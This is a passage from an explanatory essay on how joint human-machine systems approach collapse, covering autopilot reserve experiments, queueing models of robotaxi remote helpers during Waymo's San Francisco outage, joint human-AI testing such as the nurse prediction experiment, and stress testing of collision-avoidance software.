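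Three people, again including one pilot, also faced a milder failure, with alerts after 0, 6.2 and 10 seconds. The 6.2-second alert, which was based on reserve, again led to the lowest tracking error, 217, compared with 236 for the immediate alert, 259 for the late one and 408 for the autopilot alone. But the handovers were about equally rough in all three conditions, and Eraslan and colleagues found no significant difference in remaining capacity. With three participants, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

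In both versions, the computer tracked the reserve and the participants responded to a sound, usually within about a second, so neither version tested whether people can sense a shrinking reserve themselves. The results are evidence about when to alert a pilot who is ready and waiting, but a pilot busy with a checklist might take much longer to respond.

### A pilot who adjusts the autopilot

In the second experiment, the autopilot flew a simulated F-16 fighter throughout, while ten participants from the first experiment supervised. Their screen showed the remaining capacity, how well the aircraft was following its commands, and how far the autopilot had relaxed those commands. During each test, the actuators' effectiveness suddenly dropped to 20 percent of normal and later to 15 percent. The participants could respond only by using a lever to set *μ* between 1 and 20.

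Eraslan and colleagues compared flights using the participants' settings with three autopilots that flew without human help. One used the same method with *μ* fixed at 50, another adapted to the damage without using *μ*, and the third was a standard optimal controller. The capacity score was 1.16 with the participants' settings and 0.81, 0.92 and 0.84 with the three autopilots.

The fairest comparison of tracking is with the autopilot that had *μ* fixed at 50, since its altitude error before the first failure was the same as with the participants' settings. After the failures, that error rose by 0.10 with the fixed setting and by only 0.0051 with the participants' settings. Command degradation was also about fourteen times lower with the participants' settings. The other two autopilots had far larger altitude errors before anything failed, so their results are harder to interpret.

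These figures for the participants come from a rerun of the simulation. In the live tests, the computer also gave the autopilot an estimate of how badly the actuators were damaged, with an error of 0.2. That is a large error when the true effectiveness is 0.15 or 0.20, but the estimate still reduced the rise in altitude error from 0.0051 to 0.0036.

An average score can hide the times when an aircraft has no control range left. The optimal controller's capacity reached zero many times during the flight, yet it scored 0.84, slightly more than the autopilot with the fixed setting, which also repeatedly ran out of control range.

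Ten participants are too few to conclude much about pilots in general, and most of them were students. More importantly, the failures were not surprises in Woods's sense. The experimenters had taught the participants a good value of *μ* for each level of damage and let them practice with two failures in a row. A colored line and a sound then announced each failure and its severity. The experiment supports the claim that a trained person can manage a known trade-off using a display of remaining capacity. Graceful extensibility would require coping with a failure that the training did not cover.

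### The reserve that people hold

The capacity of the joint system to respond depends on both the airplane's free control range and the crew's spare attention, but the formula for actuators covers only the control range. A pilot may have no attention to spare while most of the airplane's control range is free, or a calm and rested crew may be flying an airplane whose elevator has jammed.

Human reserve is harder to express as a fraction of a limit. An aircraft's elevator stops at a known angle, but a nurse's limit depends on sleep, experience and which patients need care. People also create capacity that an inventory would not include. Woods cites *Being Bumpable*, a study by the physician Richard Cook of how intensive care staff work when their unit is nearly full. Bumpable patients are those whom staff could move elsewhere if someone sicker arrived. Counting empty beds would rank a full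 unit with three bumpable patients below a unit with one empty bed and no bumpable patients, even though the first can admit three more people and the second only one.

Even so, staff reserve is fairly easy to calculate when the work consists of many short, similar tasks, such as requests from robotaxis.

### The helpers as a queue

Let requests arrive at random at an average rate of *λ* a minute, and let each of *c* helpers handle an average of *μ* a minute. (This *μ* is unrelated to the autopilot setting.) Handling times follow an exponential distribution, which means that most requests are quick but a few take several times the average. If *a* = *λ*/*μ* is the average number of helpers needed, the probability that all of them are busy when a request arrives is

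$$C=\frac{\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\dfrac{a^c}{c!}\,\dfrac{c}{c-a}}$$

and the mean wait before a helper picks up a request is

$$W=\frac{C}{c\mu-\lambda}$$

With ten helpers who each handle one request a minute, the results are:

| Requests per minute | Helpers free on average | Mean wait | Picked up within three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.4 seconds | 100% |
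| 8 | 2 | 12 seconds | 99.9% |
| 9 | 1 | 40 seconds | 97% |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 99 seconds | 82% |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.6 minutes | 29% |
| 10.5 | 0 | grows without limit | falls toward zero |

As demand rises from five to eight requests a minute, the number of free helpers in the fleet falls from five to two, while the share of requests picked up within three minutes falls by a tenth of a percentage point. A manager who watched only that share would see decompensation too late. The number of free helpers falls steadily as demand rises and gives an earlier warning.

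The wait grows so quickly near the limit because the spare handling rate, *cμ* − *λ*, is in the denominator. Reducing that rate from 5 to 0.5 would make the wait ten times as long even if *C* stayed the same. *C* also rises from 4 percent to 83 percent, so the wait becomes about 230 times as long.

At 10.5 requests a minute, the backlog grows by an average of one request every two minutes. After an hour, about 30 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about three minutes. The formula for *W* no longer applies, because the wait has no stable average. In a real fleet, the growth would eventually stop, because a car waiting for an answer sends no further requests. The earlier equation for a fleet of 600 cars includes this effect. In that equation, 10.5 requests a minute corresponds to about 67 cars among dark signals, and the time to an answer settles at about two minutes. The simple queue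 therefore overstates the effect of a slight overload, at least as long as stopped cars do not block others and cause new requests.

The formula also assumes that demand stays constant long enough for the queue to settle. At 9.5 requests a minute, settling takes hours, so a twenty-minute surge would usually cause shorter waits than the table shows. And it assumes that helpers always work at the same speed, but people may hurry when they see a long queue, which raises capacity for a while, or slow down as they tire.

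Engineers must also decide whether to express the reserve as a percentage or as a number of requests a minute. When the company improved its software and cut its helpers from ten to five, the ordinary load fell from five requests a minute to 2.5. On average, half of the helpers are still free, and the mean wait rises only from 0.4 to 3 seconds. But ten helpers can absorb five extra requests a minute, and five helpers can absorb only 2.5. A power cut adds the same number of requests whatever the size of the team, so a reserve expressed as a percentage doesn't show that the smaller team is less able to handle one.

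### The San Francisco outage

In January 2026, Waymo gave a timeline of the previous month's power outage to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid robotaxi rides in the state. According to Waymo (2026), some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars handled them without notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and the helpers took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped in the middle of one, which forced drivers to swerve around them. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or send them back to their depots.

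Waymo's operation appeared normal for five hours and then broke down in less than one, which looks like decompensation. But Waymo has not published the helpers' workload. Their reserve may have shrunk steadily from noon, or a burst of requests at 5 p.m. may have overwhelmed a team that had been mostly idle.

There was also trouble in the early hours. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes a fire crew that reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to spend time moving a Waymo that was blocking traffic there.

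Waymo hasn't published enough data to apply the queue formula. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per helper, compared with 60 in the invented fleet. But the formula also needs the rate of requests and the time each one takes. When Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies about their remote helpers, none disclosed how often the helpers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

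A rough calculation, assuming that each of the day's 7,000 crossings of dark signals required a one-minute confirmation, shows how much depends on the missing data. If the requests had been spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., about eleven would have arrived each minute, and 70 helpers could easily have handled them alongside their other work. If they had all arrived within one hour, there would have been 117 a minute, far more than 70 helpers could answer. The true pattern was presumably somewhere in between, and many crossings needed no confirmation.

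The number of stalled cars was also slow to emerge. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company withheld it at a hearing. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed in its filing that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. and had together made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some news coverage mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo warned that the total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

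The number of these stops is a crude measure of output, because a car that stands still for 121 seconds counts the same as one that blocks a street for forty minutes. The city has asked for the duration and location of each stop, but Waymo treats these details as confidential.

### How one team's overload reached another

The shortage of capacity spread from the helpers to the city's 911 dispatchers. Emergency services can call a Waymo hotline when a car is in their way. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The overloaded hotline took up their time on a day when they received 3,978 emergency calls, compared with an average of 2,785.

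A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance that had set out at 5:14 p.m., which arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. San Francisco's mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the cars be taken off the road, Axios reported, and the company complied. The call was an improvised way around a saturated channel, and a city cannot count such calls as part of its reserve because either person may be too busy to answer.

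SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its summary of a March 2026 city hearing that Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the same surge that delayed the helpers. A measure of the helpers' free capacity would therefore have given warning of the hotline delays too. It would not have covered the dispatchers, who work for the city, and whether to include them depends on where the joint system is taken to end.

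Reports of trouble also lagged behind the overload. The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, so anyone relying on complaints to decide when to act would have acted too late.

An earlier sign came on June 8, 2025, while the city's emergency operations center was active. Dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the line without getting an effective response. That emergency was much smaller than the December outage, so the hotline had evidently been short of capacity for at least six months, though nobody would have noticed on ordinary days.

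### What Waymo and its regulators changed

Waymo's main technical fixes detect demand on the helpers sooner or reduce it. Its staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This is the right kind of measurement for catching decompensation, because it tracks the load on the helpers before cars stall. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations. Waymo also said it was adapting its confirmation rules to its current scale.

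The company has said less about how much capacity it can add. At the March hearing, one of its managers described systems that add helpers when demand rises, but another could not say how many extra staff were hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Myrna Melgar, a member of the city's governing board, called the company's support infrastructure "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for disasters. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings had already called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, as Carrier Management (2025) reported.

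A rule for marking regions as blacked out also helps only in blackouts. It would not have freed the more than 30 Waymos that, according to KQED, got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show on July 4, 2026, and blocked it for hours.

The California Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions, and in August approved the company's expansion to more of the state. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists incident response teams, operational mitigations and communication with riders among the procedures Waymo described. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the December outage. The commission's staff replied that safety on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles.

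A state law also required companies, by July 1, 2026, to connect emergency services to a human operator within 30 seconds. This directly addresses the dispatchers' complaint, but it again sets a standard for output. A hotline with one operator can meet that standard every day for a year and still fail when three crews call at once.

The Department of Motor Vehicles issued rules in April 2026 that require companies to report each "vehicle immobilization." The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the reports must include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several cars from the same company were immobilized at once. The last item could help reveal a shared overload. But a stop counts as an immobilization only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive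 it, on the spot or remotely. More than 1,500 of the 1,593 stops in the December outage ended when the cars drove on by themselves. The reports would exclude such stops, which are the most likely to show that helpers are falling behind.

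## Testing people and machines together

A count of free helpers shows how soon someone can answer a stalled car, but not whether the answer will be right. Suppose the robotaxi company adds software that recommends an option with each request. Helpers who accept the recommendations without checking them can handle more requests a minute, so more helpers are free. But if the software recommends driving over a fire hose, an idle helper may approve it as readily as a busy one. The company can find out whether helpers catch such mistakes only by watching them work with both good and bad recommendations.

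Most testing doesn't examine people and machines together. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have focused on the technology's performance and reliability, and not on how integrating it with operators may affect performance. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* makes a similar criticism of medicine, where researchers still often compare AI with physicians, although a hospital needs to know whether physicians do better with AI than without it, and under what conditions.

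### How a joint test works

Since 2020, researchers at Ohio State University's Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory have developed a method called Joint Activity Testing. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that the method is meant to evaluate how a joint human-machine system performs as the challenge to it increases.

The tester chooses cases that range from easy to hard and varies how well the machine performs, so that participants sometimes work with a machine that is right, sometimes with a mediocre one and sometimes with one that is badly wrong. The tester scores the result that person and machine reach together. Finally, people work through the same cases without the machine to provide a baseline.

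The table shows invented results for the recommendation software. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which a helper chose a safe option within a minute.

| Situation | Helper alone | Software right | Software partly right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parked van blocks the lane | 96 | 98 | 95 | 90 |
| A police officer waves cars through a red light | 88 | 96 | 85 | 62 |
| A fire hose crosses a dark intersection | 74 | 92 | 68 | 25 |

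Suppose the three situations are equally common, and the software is right 90 percent of the time, partly right 7 percent and wrong 3 percent. Helpers then choose well in 93 percent of cases with the software and 86 percent without it. A company that looked only at this average would install the software.

The columns show how much less often helpers choose well in the hardest situation than in the easiest: 22 points less when they work alone, 6 with correct recommendations, and 65 with wrong ones. Wrong recommendations would probably also be concentrated in the hardest situation. If the software were right in 70 percent of the fire hose cases and wrong in the other 30 percent, helpers would choose well in 72 percent of all fire hose cases, slightly less often than they do alone.

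Testers can easily neglect the baseline in the first column. Machines often go wrong on unusual cases, which people may also find hard. Without the baseline, a tester who saw a score of 25 could not tell whether the software had misled the helpers or the helpers would have struggled without it.

Such tests take a lot of work. Twenty trials in each of this small table's twelve cells would take 240 human decisions, and each added situation would take another eighty. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, acknowledge that the method requires considerable planning and expertise and is slower than automated tests of an algorithm. The laboratory also offers a less demanding method for early screening. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, list fourteen rules for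 displays and machines that people work with. One is that a display should show current data beside past values, so that a nurse can see, for example, that a low heart rate is normal for a patient who runs marathons. In the last round of development, thirteen practitioners each used the rules to rate two technologies on a five-point scale. Such ratings can expose a bad display, but they don't measure what users do when the machine is wrong.

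### Extensibility plots

In a 2020 conference paper, Morey and four colleagues proposed a way to analyze *extensibility plots*, named after Woods's graceful extensibility, to anticipate how a joint system will perform. The laboratory's plots show joint performance against challenge, so they are performance curves with challenge as the stress. A tester can draw one curve for people alone and others for people with the machine, then look for the point where the machine stops helping.

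One curve is often not enough, because people can maintain one kind of performance by sacrificing another. A nurse may stay just as accurate with difficult patients by taking three times as long over each one, so a plot of accuracy alone would be flat. The laboratory's later *Joint Performance Graphs* therefore cover both efficiency and accuracy.

Morey and Rayo say they designed the method to help testers anticipate responses to untested scenarios. Ohio State University goes further in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, telling potential licensees that the method quantifies brittleness and enables predictions beyond the test conditions, but it gives no formula for either.

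A good fit to the tested cases does not justify a prediction outside the tested range. For the ten helpers, a straight line fitted to the queue formula's results at five, eight and nine requests a minute predicts that, at 9.9 requests a minute, they will pick up 97 percent within three minutes. The formula gives 29 percent. The formula can predict this collapse because it describes the mechanism that causes the collapse. Anyone who extrapolates from a fitted curve alone has to assume that whatever shaped the curve within the tested range will also shape it outside that range.

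Testers can partly check that assumption by predicting scores on the hardest cases from scores on the easier ones. In the table, helpers with wrong recommendations score 90 in the first situation and 62 in the second. If the three situations are equally far apart in difficulty, a straight line predicts 34 for the third, but the actual score is 25. For helpers alone, the line predicts 80 and the actual score is 74. Both predictions are too high, so a tester should not trust the same line for a fourth, harder situation. The check also requires the tester to set the difficulty scale before seeing any scores.

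### The nurse experiment

The laboratory's largest test appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the scenario was remote monitoring, and every display included the patient's demographics, vital signs and lab results. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10 (1 to 10 in Morey and colleagues' essay). Good performance meant high concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

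The cases came in four versions. The first had no AI assistance. The second showed an algorithm's predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention. The third had annotations highlighting the data that mattered for the patient's condition, and the fourth had both.

Participants performed 53 to 67 percent better than without AI when its predictions were most correct, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone affected performance in a similar way to predictions, but less strongly. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed everything else.

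The practical size of these effects is hard to judge because the same change in ratings can give very different percentages, depending on how it is scored. A score that cannot go below zero, such as the share of correct decisions, cannot drop by more than 100 percent, but several other scores could produce a drop that large. Suppose a misleading prediction lowers the average concern for emergency patients from 7 to 4 and raises it for the others from 3 to 5. The gap between the two groups goes from 4 to −1, which is 125 percent worse. The distance from a perfect 10 for the emergency patients goes from 3 to 6, which is 100 percent worse. The average concern for those patients is 43 percent lower.

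Neither the essay nor the university's announcement defines the score behind the percentages, gives a margin of error, or explains what the two ends of each range mean. The announcement also rounds the benefit to between 50 and 60 percent. The direction of the effect is clear, but "120 percent worse" cannot be read as a number of missed emergencies.

If the percentages for gains and losses are comparable, the midpoints of the ranges imply that a tool that gave its best predictions in nine cases out of ten and its worst in the tenth would still improve performance by about 43 percent on average. The average effect would be negative only if more than about 36 percent of the predictions were of the worst kind. A hospital that cares more about one missed emergency than about several small improvements would want to stop using the tool at a much lower percentage.

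The published percentages also come from the two extremes of machine performance. They show that joint performance depends heavily on whether the algorithm is right, but not whether joint performance falls steadily or abruptly as predictions get worse.

### Why separate tests would not have predicted it

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case. The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants without AI handled easily. Participants who saw misleading predictions on those cases consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and vice versa. A manager who had tested the nurses and the algorithm separately might instead have expected each to make up for the other's weaknesses.

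A small calculation shows what the separate tests leave out. Suppose nurses alone judge 90 percent of routine cases and 60 percent of subtle ones correctly, while an algorithm is right in 50 percent of the routine cases and 90 percent of the subtle ones. If their errors are independent and the pair succeeds whenever either is right, they will judge 95 percent of routine cases and 96 percent of subtle ones correctly. But suppose the nurses adopt the algorithm's answer four times out of five, whether or not it is right, and otherwise rely on their own judgment:

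$$\text{routine: }0.8\times 50+0.2\times 90=58\%\qquad \text{subtle: }0.8\times 90+0.2\times 60=84\%$$

On routine cases, the nurses now do far worse than they did alone. The result depends on how often they follow the algorithm, and especially on whether they follow it less when it is wrong. Testing either the nurses or the algorithm alone cannot measure that. Morey and colleagues report that their participants did not reliably recognize when the predictions were right or wrong. They attribute this to a change in how people think about a patient after seeing a prediction, rather than to laziness or a decision to let the computer do the work.

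The rate at which people follow a machine also varies. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports experiments in which participants sorted shapes with automated help of varying reliability. Participants were more efficient with valid cues than with invalid ones. This gain was larger on difficult tasks when each kind of help came in its own block of trials, but the difference was less apparent when the kinds were mixed at random. Changing only the order of the trials may therefore produce a different curve.

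The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* set out to explain why, in a growing number of studies, people and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. Misled participants in the nurse experiment did even worse, falling below their own unaided level.

### How far the experiment represents hospital work

The sample of 462 was large for this kind of research. The laboratory's earlier projects mostly had 20 to 30 participants, and Rayo said the larger number gave the team high confidence in its findings. But only 12 participants, fewer than 3 percent, were licensed nurses, and most of the students were undergraduates who took part through a course. The researchers accounted for differences in clinical experience in their analysis. Morey and colleagues also say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover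 from a machine's mistakes, but data from so few licensed nurses cannot add much support to that claim.

The task was narrower than nursing, because participants only looked at a display and gave a rating. A nurse on a ward can also walk to the bed, repeat a measurement, ask a colleague or look again ten minutes later. Any of these could reveal a wrong prediction, though on a busy night there may be no time for them. The experiment is closer to remote monitoring, where staff do work from a screen, although they can also phone the ward.

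Ten cases are also too few to show what months of use would do. Nurses might learn which patients the algorithm misjudges, or they might lose the habit of checking. A study of endoscopists, who look for growths in the colon, points toward the second possibility (Fortune, 2025). An AI system had marked suspicious areas with a green box, and the doctors did worse when they later worked without it. The lead researcher, Romańczyk, suspected that they had come to depend on the box to show them where to look, but the team had not expected the result and had no data on its cause.

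There is little evidence from working hospitals. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that can carry out tasks with some independence, found thirteen reports that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI in live work. So although the experiment is good evidence that a confident wrong prediction can lead people to miss what they would otherwise have noticed, it is weak evidence about how many patients that would harm.

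### Does more automation make failures worse?

Human factors researchers debated a broader version of this result long before the nurse experiment. They describe automation by its *degree*, which rises as a machine takes over later stages of a task and does more at each stage. The stages are gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a drug and run the pump that delivers it.

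Some researchers claim that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload in routine conditions, but worsens performance when the automation fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The claim is disputed, but if it is right, more automation will often make a joint system more brittle.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, counting statistically insignificant differences as ties. They calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse.

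| | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments with data | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| Experiments that moved from analyzing information to choosing actions | +0.68 | −0.90 |

The second row suggested that the danger is greatest when the machine starts to choose actions, but only two experiments seem to have supplied the −0.90 correlation. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments. Because the method uses ranks, the correlations show how consistently performance gets worse with more automation, but not by how much.

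Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the claim with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of help from a computerized procedure system. Their situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, contrary to the lumberjack effect. The predicted effects on workload and on performance during failures did not appear.

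Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure system had never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close while the system kept working, and good support might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. This objection is sound. The result matters to a plant owner, but it does not show what a crew would do if the system recommended a wrong step. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare that with performance when something went wrong. Its measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not what the readings were. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

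None of this shows that the claim holds for complex work. Wickens and colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis had few studies of real operators in realistic settings, and leave the question open. Jamieson and Skraaning had earlier argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so results from simple ones cannot predict performance in complex ones. If so, one simulated plant is also an unreliable guide to other workplaces. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, studied another complex control task and found that people felt less burdened as automation increased, even during disruptions, and that their performance varied least at the highest level. As with the valve, though, the disruptions were in the work and were not failures of the automation.

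Part of the disagreement is about what should count as a failure. Skraaning and Jamieson returned to this question in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people respond, and they use three aviation safety events to challenge the narrow ones. The definition matters for any joint test because a shutdown alerts users that they need to take over, while a machine that keeps running and gives a wrong answer provides no such cue. In the nurse experiment, the drop in performance came from wrong answers.

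Australian researchers reported an experiment in 2025 in which 192 people did a simulated air traffic control task. Some had an aid that highlighted aircraft in conflict but left the person to resolve the conflict, some had an automatic resolver, and some had both. The automation failed once. The proportion of people who missed the failure was 42 percentage points higher with the highlighting aid alone than with the resolver alone, apparently because people relied on the highlighting to know where to look. When only the resolver failed, people who had both noticed 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolver. When both failed, people who had both were more likely to miss the failure than people who had only the resolver.

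This fits the nurse experiment better than the simple version of the lumberjack effect. The algorithm in that experiment only assessed patients and didn't choose treatments. Milder problems would have been expected at that stage from the 2014 analysis, yet participants performed worse with the algorithm's worst predictions than with no help. A machine that directs attention or frames the situation may do as much harm when it is wrong as one that acts. Two experiments with different tasks and scores can't establish that as a rule, but they are enough reason not to treat a low degree of automation as proof that a joint system will fail gently.

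Researchers first found these effects in experiments with trained operators in limited domains, as Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026) point out in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*. A generative AI chatbot, by contrast, can handle all four stages at once, on almost any subject, for people with no training in using it. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the effects persist, grow or change under these conditions. A joint test would also be harder to design for a chatbot than for an early warning tool, because the tester would have to decide which of the chatbot's many uses to grade from easy to hard.

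## Locating the point of collapse with limited tests

A joint test with a few hundred human decisions will usually miss a failure that happens once in ten thousand decisions. Simulators can run far more trials, so engineers often test the autonomous part alone or with simulated people to look for the conditions in which it fails. The number of trials still limits what they can conclude.

### How many tests a low failure rate takes

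Suppose the robotaxi company draws *n* situations at random from everyday driving, and its software handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

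Running 300 tests without a failure supports only the claim that the software fails less than 1 percent of the time. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) notes that the US military fields systems containing explosives and similar materials only after analysts have put the chance of a catastrophic failure below a set limit, typically 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 million or 30 million trials, respectively, without such a failure, so the analysts build an argument from all the available evidence instead.

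The bound also assumes that the tests resemble use, and this assumption is weakest near the boundary. Suppose the fleet seizes up whenever an outage affects more than 100 cars, and such outages total one hour a year. If the company checks 3,000 randomly chosen minutes, there is a 71 percent chance that none of them falls within that hour. The company would then conclude, correctly, that the fleet fails less than 0.1 percent of the time. But if the electric utility starts shutting off power during windstorms, and large outages increase to 50 hours a year, the failure rate rises to 0.57 percent, almost six times the bound, even though the fleet has not changed.

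Sparrow and colleagues expect this problem to be common, because nobody is likely to know how often an autonomous system will meet each combination of conditions. They also warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. For example, 30,000 crossings by 600 identical cars on one sunny afternoon are not 30,000 independent tests.

Experience in aviation suggests that wrong assumptions about the environment are a bigger danger than too few tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that the problems have been in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for example, the developers had not dealt with the hazard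 of a single faulty sensor. Testers who share the developers' wrong assumptions will leave the same cases out of their tests.

### Finding a boundary on one scale

Engineers need very few tests if they can measure stress on a single scale and know that performance only gets worse as stress rises. Suppose the company counts an outage as a failure if the wait for a helper settles above three minutes, and a tester knows that the limit lies between 0 and 600 affected cars. The tester first simulates an outage affecting 300 cars. That outage counts as a failure, so the tester tries 150 and keeps halving the remaining range, testing 75, 37, 56, 65, 70, 72, 73 and 74. These ten simulations place the boundary between 74 and 75 cars.

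If the result varies from run to run, the tester has to repeat the test at each level and fit a fragility curve. A more serious difficulty is that most systems face several stresses at once. The fleet's boundary also depends on the number of helpers on duty, the weather, the traffic and the state of the phone network. Ten such factors at ten levels each give ten billion combinations, and the boundary is a surface running through them. Engineers can't test them all, so they need a way to search for the combinations that make the system fail.

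### Adaptive stress testing

One approach is to feed a system abnormal data until it does something unsafe. Carnegie Mellon's robotics center offers a tool for this, which NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems* describes. Its inputs include sensor readings outside the possible range. Adaptive stress testing is more selective, because it uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbance. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the algorithm, which works roughly as follows:

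1. The simulator starts from a fixed scene, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the pilots. The simulator moves everything forward one step and reports how probable that disturbance was.
3. When the run ends, the algorithm scores it by whether a failure occurred, how close the run came to one, and how probable the disturbances were.
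4. The algorithm starts again, favoring disturbances that led to high scores but also trying some that it has neglected. After a set number of runs, it returns the run with the highest score.

If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at time *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the simulation, the score is

$$G=\sum_t \log p(x_t\mid s_t)+\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

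*R*ₑ is a fixed reward for a failure, and *d* is the distance by which a run missed failure. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that fail, the most probable scores highest. The table shows three invented runs with *R*ₑ set to zero.

| Probabilities of the disturbances | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | near collision | −6.9 |
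| 0.01, 0.5, 0.5 | near collision | −6.0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | aircraft pass 2,000 feet apart | −2,002.1 |

The score includes probability because almost any system will fail if the disturbances are extreme enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, and a designer learns little from a search that keeps finding that case.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that detects an impending collision between aircraft and tells the pilots to climb, descend or hold their course. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Their search algorithm used 2,000 runs for each of 100 starting scenes with two aircraft and found failures from 18 of the scenes. With three aircraft and 1,000 runs per scene, it found failures from 25 of 100. Random sampling found no failures from the two-aircraft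 scenes with the same computing time as the algorithm.

ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. In a few of the failures involving three aircraft, each aircraft received contradictory messages from the other two. All three pilots then got the same instruction, and the aircraft closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

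### What the search results mean

The search's 18 percent figure overstates the software's failure rate, because Lee and colleagues chose starting scenes that were likely to lead to a near collision, and the algorithm then looked for the disturbances that would cause one. They also cite a study that simulated about six million encounters using a statistical model of US air traffic. A later version of ACAS X allowed near collisions in about 0.017 percent of those, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure.

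The overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. Suppose the most likely sequence of events leading to a failure has a probability of 1 in 1 million, and 10,000 other sequences each have a probability of 1 in 10 million. The other sequences add up to 1 in 1,000, so a search that finds only the most likely one has found about a thousandth of the risk.

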